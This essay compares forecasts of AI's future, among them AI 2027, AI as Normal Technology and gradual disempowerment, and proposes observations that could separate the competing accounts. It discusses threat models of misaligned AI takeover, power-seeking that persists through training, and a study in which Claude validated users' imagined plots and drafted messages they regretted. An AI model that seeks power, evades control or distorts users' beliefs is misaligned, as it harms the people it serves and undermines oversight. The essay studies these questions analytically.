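The AI Futures Project published its scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI agents overtake humans at virtually every task within about two years, as Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarises it, and the United States and China are in an arms race. In October 2027, a company finds evidence that its best system is misaligned, and the ending depends on how it responds. In one ending, the company carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and switches to systems it can monitor, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

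Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt and adapt to those products. Each stage takes time. A language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product built on one. Tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it will be useful. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to move slowly when mistakes have serious consequences, however capable the model is.

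In July 2025 members of both groups attended a workshop and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future, but found none. That November they published a joint statement of what they agree on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

The forecasters all described AI as a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They thought AI might reach top human scores on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they also wouldn't have been surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, with most people still in work and no AI able to discover new science independently.

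They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people shouldn't let current AI systems control critical infrastructure, and that rapid improvement of AI in secret could be catastrophic. They disagree about what happens later.

| Question | Authors of AI 2027 | Authors of AI as Normal Technology |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, because building it requires slow feedback from the real world |
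| What if AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | Other obstacles, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |
| What do high benchmark scores mean? | Some are important evidence that automated AI research is close | They say little about whether AI can do the job |
| Will people still be better at many jobs? | Not once strong AGI exists | Yes, for at least 50 years |
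| Can people control very capable AI without solving alignment? | Controls will probably fail as systems become superhuman | Other controls will help to manage the effects |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their account of AI as a normal technology will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. If there is still no strong AGI in 2036, that would count against AI 2027, though less decisively, because its forecast is a median date, which leaves a 50% chance that strong AGI arrives later.

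People can still disagree about whether a prediction has come true. Narayanan and Kapoor define strong AGI partly by a system's surroundings, so the same model might qualify in one economy but not another. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test has a date, but people who already disagree about AI will probably disagree about whether a given assistant "works". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that it is hard to understand either worldview while committed to the other.

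Some of what the two groups agreed on may be wrong. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that an unreleased model had written 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs, though it warned that the unchecked ones could contain errors. If the results hold up and the model needed little help, AI was already making discoveries on its own more than two years before the date in the joint statement. Their benchmark prediction has held up better. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve completely, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score on its standard setup rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September.

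### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 has compared its own scenario with events. It estimated that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace it had described, and raised this to about 75% in a July 2026 update.

The scenario takes 30 months, from April 2025 to the choice in October 2027. At a constant 65% of that pace, the same events would take 46 months, until early 2029. At 75%, they would take 40 months, until August 2028. The forecast was too fast, but much closer than a forecast that AI progress would stall.

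An average can hide the most important part of a forecast. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. At the first review, its authors estimated that this speed-up had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. One author replied that nobody can observe this quantity directly, and that most of the shortfall came from revising their estimate for April 2025. Both points are reasonable, but they make the speed-up the hardest part of the forecast to grade, even though the rest depends on it.

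Newer evidence on research automation is also difficult to interpret. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. Automating a large share of the work may also speed up research only slightly, if the remaining tasks are the slow ones.

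Even if all the scenario's predictions about pace came true, that wouldn't confirm that AI will take over. The scenario's two endings share every event up to October 2027, so nothing before then can favour one over the other. Accurate predictions about pace can still make powerful AI seem closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of takeover at 30% if strong AGI arrives by 2035 and 2% if it doesn't. If fast progress raises their estimate of an early arrival from 40% to 60%, their overall estimate of takeover rises from 13% to 19%. The 30% hasn't changed, and evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as research on the goals trained systems develop.

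### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did commit to a number in one case, a debate with Paul Christiano in 2021 and 2022 about the speed of AI progress. Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected progress to be smoother than Yudkowsky did. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that by 2025 an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students.

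In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. The competition's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Yudkowsky had won, but Christiano did better on the hardest problem. He had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving it, and neither system solved the sixth.

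Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Someone who had thought the two equally good forecasters of mathematical AI should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Yudkowsky stood to gain more from the bet because he gave a higher chance to a result both men thought unlikely. Still, anyone who had said 60% would have beaten him by nearly four to one.

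The result is much weaker evidence about takeover. Christiano is more worried than the optimists Yudkowsky usually argues with, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in five. The bet was about how fast AI would learn mathematics, and both men's broader theories allow for a gold medal in 2025 or in 2030. Learning which theory is better would take many such bets on questions where the theories clearly require different answers.

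The medal also came sooner than the participants in FRI's earlier tournament had expected. In 2022 the experts, who were more worried about extinction, predicted an Olympiad gold in 2030, and the superforecasters predicted one in 2035. The experts were closer, though still five years too late. This is some reason to trust them more on the speed of AI progress, but it doesn't show whether they are right about what powerful AI will do.

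### Whether the probabilities mean anything

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor considered three ways to justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI. There are no past cases to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from, which leaves personal judgment. They see no reason to think anyone's judgment is reliable on this question.

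Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that closed within two years, which are very different from whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It is also hard to verify skill with small probabilities, because that takes many resolved questions and the extinction question will resolve only once. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent rare events a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. If none happens, it takes about 250 events before the record favours the lower forecast by ten to one.

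The spread of opinion in FRI's project supports this criticism. At the start, one sceptic put the risk at one in a billion and another put it at 3%, which is 30 million times higher.

Answers also change with how the question is asked. When FRI asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was around 5%. The median fell to less than one in a million when people instead gave odds and saw examples of very unlikely events for comparison.

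The specialists' answers also changed when they had more time and the wording was revised. They answered two questions twice, first in about ten minutes and later, with the new wording, in about an hour. One question was about AI killing large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The median concerned participant said this would mean a 37% risk of existential catastrophe in the quick version and 17% in the longer one. The same kind of disaster therefore seemed a reason for alarm in the first version and for some reassurance in the second. Extra time for thought may explain part of the change, but if so, the quick answers, which make up most of the data, deserve less weight.

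Forecasts also depend on how the outcome is defined. The median sceptic gave AI a 1% chance of killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary called its focus on extinction misleading, because the reader shared the concerned group's worries but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as other extremely bad outcomes.

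People who defend such estimates reply that decisions can't wait for better ones. *Big bang, low bar* compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Like people forecasting AI risk, those engineers had no large trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to work with rough probabilities based on expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice. The article accepts that a tiny chance of a huge disaster isn't enough reason to forbid everything, but points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

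This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a reliable number as a reason to assume the risk is zero, but it is less convincing for policies that depend on the exact number. The shuttle engineers knew how the seals had behaved on earlier flights, and no one has that kind of record for superintelligence. Some of FRI's sceptics thought the number hardly mattered. One said the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

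Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also much weaker against forecasts that people can score. Someone who gives a 30% chance that METR will report a particular ability by 2030 will soon have a track record, especially if they make many such forecasts. But that record is only weak support for their forecasts about 2100. FRI itself leaves open how much people should trust whichever group does better in 2030 about the rest of the century.

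*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by FRI in 2026, reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Another FRI survey, from that spring, gave a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If experts underestimated progress on benchmarks, their AGI dates may also be too late, unless Narayanan and Kapoor are right that high test scores translate only slowly into useful work.

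## Observations that would separate the competing accounts

An observation helps to choose between the five accounts only if it is more likely under some than under others. People must also be able to see it before the outcome, while the answer is still useful. Someone must fix the threshold, source and date in advance, so that nobody can decide afterwards what counts.

The prediction "AI will weaken workers" has no threshold, source or date. A better version would be "Labour's share of US business output will be below 48% in the first official figure for the fourth quarter of 2030." Anyone could check that, but the result wouldn't help choose between two accounts that make such a fall equally likely.

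Gradual disempowerment depends especially heavily on measurements like this, because it predicts no attack or coup that would settle the matter.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, states and cultures serve people even as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another, which may matter more, is that these systems need human work and thought to function. It is hard to tell how much more, because no society has ever run without human labour.

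Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Companies supply coffee because people want it and can pay for it, mainly with money they earn by working. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sums to do, and AI might do that as well. If AI systems did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

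Competition would drive the change, because a company that checks every decision its AI systems make will be slower than one that doesn't. AI systems are also cheap to copy, while people take years to train. Even the expectation of automation could speed up the change, by giving people less reason to learn skills they think AI will take over.

States depend on people too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies. The closest precedent they give for what might follow is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could also have less need to listen. It could also use AI for policing and surveillance, and AI systems might write laws too complex for citizens to follow.

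Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed. An early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, the erratic personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later models' training data, and a short prompt can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

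Relying on the state to protect people from the economy could move the problem to the government. If citizens lived on government payments instead of paying taxes, the government would gain power over them and need them less. Companies could also use their AI profits to lobby against rules that slowed automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of disempowerment, neither of which requires an AI system to disobey anyone. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while they control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

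The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic importance to losing political influence. Most pensioners don't work, but politicians still seek their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still is one. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and Norway still needs its workers. These examples show that political influence doesn't automatically depend on economic importance, but neither involves a state that needs almost nobody.

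The argument also requires AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while companies still needed people for a third of their work, the process might stop partway.

Finally, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Researchers could study this by recording what happens when companies or governments try to take work back from AI systems. If such attempts became slower and failed more often each year, that would be better evidence for gradual disempowerment than the amount of work people had handed over.

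### What the indicators show so far

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for all three systems, although they admit that there is often no outside standard to measure against.

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share, counted separately from labour and capital; how many major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make; how much they spend without supervision |
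| Culture | How much widely consumed content people still create; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; how well AI systems can persuade people or create new ideologies |
| State | How complex laws are; what AI does in courts, policymaking and security forces; whether voting and other democratic methods still change outcomes |

Labour's share has the longest official record of these. The official US figure was 63.9% in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). FRED's database page *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share fell by 1.6% in a year, or about 0.9 percentage points. That is about twice the average fall since 2000, which was about 0.4 points a year.

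Gradual disempowerment predicts the fall in US workers' share of GDP, but so do other explanations. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) blames automation, which includes much more than AI. The Tribune also reports that over the past year real hourly pay rose by 1.0% while output per hour rose by 2.1%, so workers got slightly richer while their share shrank. Relative disempowerment would look like this at first, but the cause could also be a good year for profits.

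These figures also show why forecasters have to choose their data source in advance. Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The official series that reached a record low covers only nonfarm businesses. Someone who chose between the two afterwards could report either a century of stability or a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) first put the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9% but later called the third quarter's 53.0% the record low, so it had presumably revised the earlier figure upwards. Such a revision could have changed who won a bet on whether the second-quarter figure would be below 53%.

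Democracy has also declined. According to BTI (2026), an index that rates developing countries and countries in transition, 55% of the states it covered in 2006 were democracies, whereas autocrats now govern 56%. Two-thirds of the countries it has rated since 2006 are less democratic than they were 20 years ago. Much of this decline happened before businesses used AI widely, so it shouldn't be counted as evidence for gradual disempowerment. A better test would check whether democracy weakens most in the countries where labour's share falls most. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a suitable source, with over 600 measures covering 202 countries and territories. Researchers would have to choose the measures before looking at the results.

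There is much less data on the cultural indicators. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two worked at Anthropic.

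| What they looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user had made moral judgments against their own values | None found |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |

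In some conversations, Claude told users that imaginary plots against them were real. In others, users sent messages Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 a day. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

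Users gave the worrying conversations more positive ratings than average, so a company that trained its models to please users could make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, worrying ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the people who leave ratings may have changed.

The study bears only indirectly on gradual disempowerment, since a chatbot can mislead someone about their partner without stopping them from voting or earning a living. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection through work. Teams with AI assistants may outcompete teams without them, and if the assistants distort the teams' judgment, the economy could drift away from human values even before AI systems work alone. So far, though, the potential for disempowerment is most common in conversations about private life. It was at least moderate in about 8% of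 conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The findings also fit the view of AI as normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites AI companions and the harm from flattering chatbots as examples of the surprises that powerful technologies bring. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to find out whether the problem shrinks as companies and users learn about it.

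### Eight observations compared

The table shows judgments of how well each account fits eight possible observations. A dagger (†) marks cells based on something the account's proponents have written. The other cells are inferences from the proponents' arguments, and the proponents might reject those inferences.

| Observation | Misaligned takeover | Human-led seizure | Gradual disempowerment | Negotiated coexistence | Normal technology |
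|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models seek power even on tasks that don't reward it | Expected: power helps with most goals | Surprising: plotters need obedient systems | Neutral†: AI systems needn't seek power | Expected†: AI systems will want power | Neutral†: outside controls can work without alignment |
| Power-seeking grows with capability, although developers try to train it out | Expected: training doesn't reach the underlying goals | Surprising: obedience should improve | Neutral†: AI systems needn't seek power | Neutral: bargains don't require alignment | Surprising: developers should be able to correct it |
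| Correcting misconduct in one setting also removes it in others | Surprising: corrections should be shallow | Expected: systems become reliably obedient | Neutral†: people can lose influence even if every system obeys | Neutral: bargains matter less | Expected: ordinary engineering works |
| AI systems keep deals when cheating would pay more at once | Neutral: weak systems may behave well for now | Neutral: the owners decide | Neutral: people can still lose influence | Expected: future trade is worth more | Neutral: tools have no stake in a deal |
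| One developer's lead keeps widening | Neutral: any developer could lose control | Expected†: exclusive access helps plotters | Neutral: companies that use AI still compete | Neutral: it depends who needs whom | Surprising: new methods usually spread |
| Labour's share falls steeply, but institutions still respond to voters | Neutral: a takeover could come later | Neutral: a coup could come later | Surprising†: voters should lose influence | Neutral: law may protect people who have lost leverage | Expected: institutions stay in charge |
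| Companies that drop human checks outgrow those that keep them | Neutral: this only creates opportunities | Neutral: this only removes people who could refuse | Expected†: competition punishes caution | Neutral: trade is possible either way | Surprising: mistakes should cost them customers |
| AI clearly beats trained teams at predicting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests | Expected: AI should become the better strategist | Neutral: useful to plotters but not essential | Expected†: AI should find new ways to influence people | Neutral: it could help or hinder bargaining | Surprising†: people with simple tools should keep up |

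The misaligned takeover column has no daggers because Yudkowsky and Soares have made few firm predictions about models weaker than superintelligence. They could change this by filling in the column themselves. Experiments and incidents so far bear on the first three rows, but none has tracked the same kind of misconduct through several generations of models while developers tried to remove it.

Power-seeking that persists across tasks does less to distinguish the accounts than its prominence in the debate suggests. Goldstein also expects AI systems to want power, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* claims that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't "even seem particularly hard". Evidence that a model wants power therefore wouldn't refute the normal technology account, though repeated escapes from well-run controls would count much more strongly against it.

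Testing whether correction carries over to other kinds of misconduct would be more informative, and AI companies could do it soon. A company could train a model not to blackmail anyone, and a separate team could then look for other misconduct in 50 settings the company had never seen. Before the test, both sides could agree that the correction carries over if misconduct falls by at least 90% in 45 of those settings. Meeting that threshold would count against misaligned takeover but make human-led seizure more plausible.

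A record of kept deals would be only weak support for negotiated coexistence, because a system that planned to take over later would also keep its deals. Broken deals would be more informative, provided that the AI systems had expected profitable trade to continue.

The row about labour's share needs a threshold for each half. Researchers could use the 48% figure for 2030 as one threshold. The other could be that V-Dem's scores for fair elections and for parliament's power to investigate the government are no lower than in 2025. If both conditions held, gradual disempowerment would look less likely, although a defender of the account could say that institutions take longer to change. Researchers should therefore also specify in advance how long a delay the account allows.

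This result would also separate two versions of negotiated coexistence. Mohseni cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who thinks people keep political bargaining power by remaining indispensable at work. Another economist, Robin Hanson, thinks people could live on income from what they own, as long as everyone, including the AI systems, accepts the law. If institutions were responsive in an economy that hardly needed workers, that would favour Hanson's version.

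The normal technology account is also hard to test in general terms. Its central claim is that there is a long path from what AI can do to its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor call this claim very weak and say it strikes many readers as "almost tautological". Such a weak claim rules out little, so their narrower predictions are better tests. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully" outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. To score this, someone would have to decide how large a difference is meaningful.

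Narayanan and Kapoor are also turning their ranking of AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system that would identify when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They say this would test their theory much more severely. Suppose agents reached that level in accounting. Little change in accounting firms over the next five years would support their theory, but their claim about slow adoption would look wrong, at least for accounting, if most firms had reorganised within a year.

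### The same result with different likelihoods

Suppose researchers find that more capable AI systems seek power more, even though developers try to train this out. Someone weighing three accounts starts with illustrative probabilities of 0.3 for misaligned takeover, 0.3 for gradual disempowerment and 0.4 for normal technology. They classify each possible future by whichever account comes true first, so that the three don't overlap.

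This person thinks the result would have a probability of 0.5 under misaligned takeover, 0.25 under gradual disempowerment and 0.1 under normal technology. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.150, 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.040.

These add up to 0.265. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15.

A critic starts with the same probabilities but thinks researchers would probably report growing power-seeking whichever account is true. More capable models can do more of everything, including misbehaving, and researchers keep designing harder tests. The critic therefore uses likelihoods of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4.

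| | Misaligned takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people's starting probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Worried person's likelihood | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Worried person's new probability | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Critic's likelihood | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Critic's new probability | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The two people agreed before the result and both accept it, but the worried person now considers misaligned takeover the most likely account, while the critic still slightly favours normal technology. More evidence of the same kind would push them further apart. After three independent results like this one, the worried person would put misaligned takeover at 88% and the critic would put it at 41%.

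Their real disagreement is about how likely the tests are to show growing power-seeking if AI is a normal technology. The worried person says 0.1 and the critic says 0.4. Researchers could investigate this directly by training several generations of models towards goals known to be harmless, running the usual tests on them, and counting how often the tests showed growing power-seeking. If they did so in four cases out of ten, the critic would be right about the tests, but if it was one in ten, the critic should move towards the worried person's view.

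Anyone who combines several rows of the table has to check that the observations are independent. For example, if corrections don't carry over to new settings, power-seeking is more likely to grow as models become more capable, so multiplying the likelihoods of these two observations would count some of the same evidence twice.

### Popular evidence that separates very little

People often change their minds about AI when a company releases a new model. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that interest in the normal technology theory surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and calls this strange. The theory predicts that AI will change society slowly even if the models improve quickly, so a disappointing release doesn't support it, and no breakthrough short of strong AGI refutes it. The theory of gradual disempowerment also doesn't depend on a breakthrough.

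The number of people who use AI is similarly uninformative. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users when Sharma and colleagues wrote their paper. That could be the start of dependence on AI or the ordinary spread of a useful product. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's more capable "thinking" models until GPT-5 began to select them automatically, nearly a year after their release. How much people let AI decide would be a better measure.

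Economic growth is another poor guide to which account is right. The normal technology account predicts that AI will eventually make people richer, and in relative disempowerment the economy also thrives by the usual measures. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this prosperity could hide people's loss of influence. To tell the accounts apart, we need to know who decides what the economy produces, which growth figures don't show.

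### Accounts that can hold together

A slow spread of AI can fit both the normal technology and gradual disempowerment accounts for decades. Under both, companies adopt AI step by step, governments keep their formal powers, and most people notice little change from one year to the next. We can tell the accounts apart only when people try to change course. Normal technology fits better if voters can still make a government restrict a profitable use of AI, while gradual disempowerment fits better if governments keep passing such restrictions but can't enforce them.

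Negotiated coexistence can become a bargain among humans. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, the bargain is with whoever controls it. For most people, that would be a company or a government, and what they could offer would depend on whether their work was still needed.

Gradual disempowerment could also make violence more likely. Goldstein thinks a conflict between humans and AI systems might be a civil war within one country, and he cites research finding that civil wars are more common in states with weak political institutions. If people had slowly lost control of their institutions, an AI rebellion might face less resistance.

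Forecasters can allow for these overlaps by giving a probability for each combination. Suppose someone puts gradual disempowerment at 30%, human-led seizure at 20% and the chance of both at 15%. The chance of at least one is then 35%, not 50%. The chance of a human-led seizure is 50% if gradual disempowerment occurs and about 7% if it doesn't, so strong evidence that voters were losing influence should also raise this person's estimate for a seizure.
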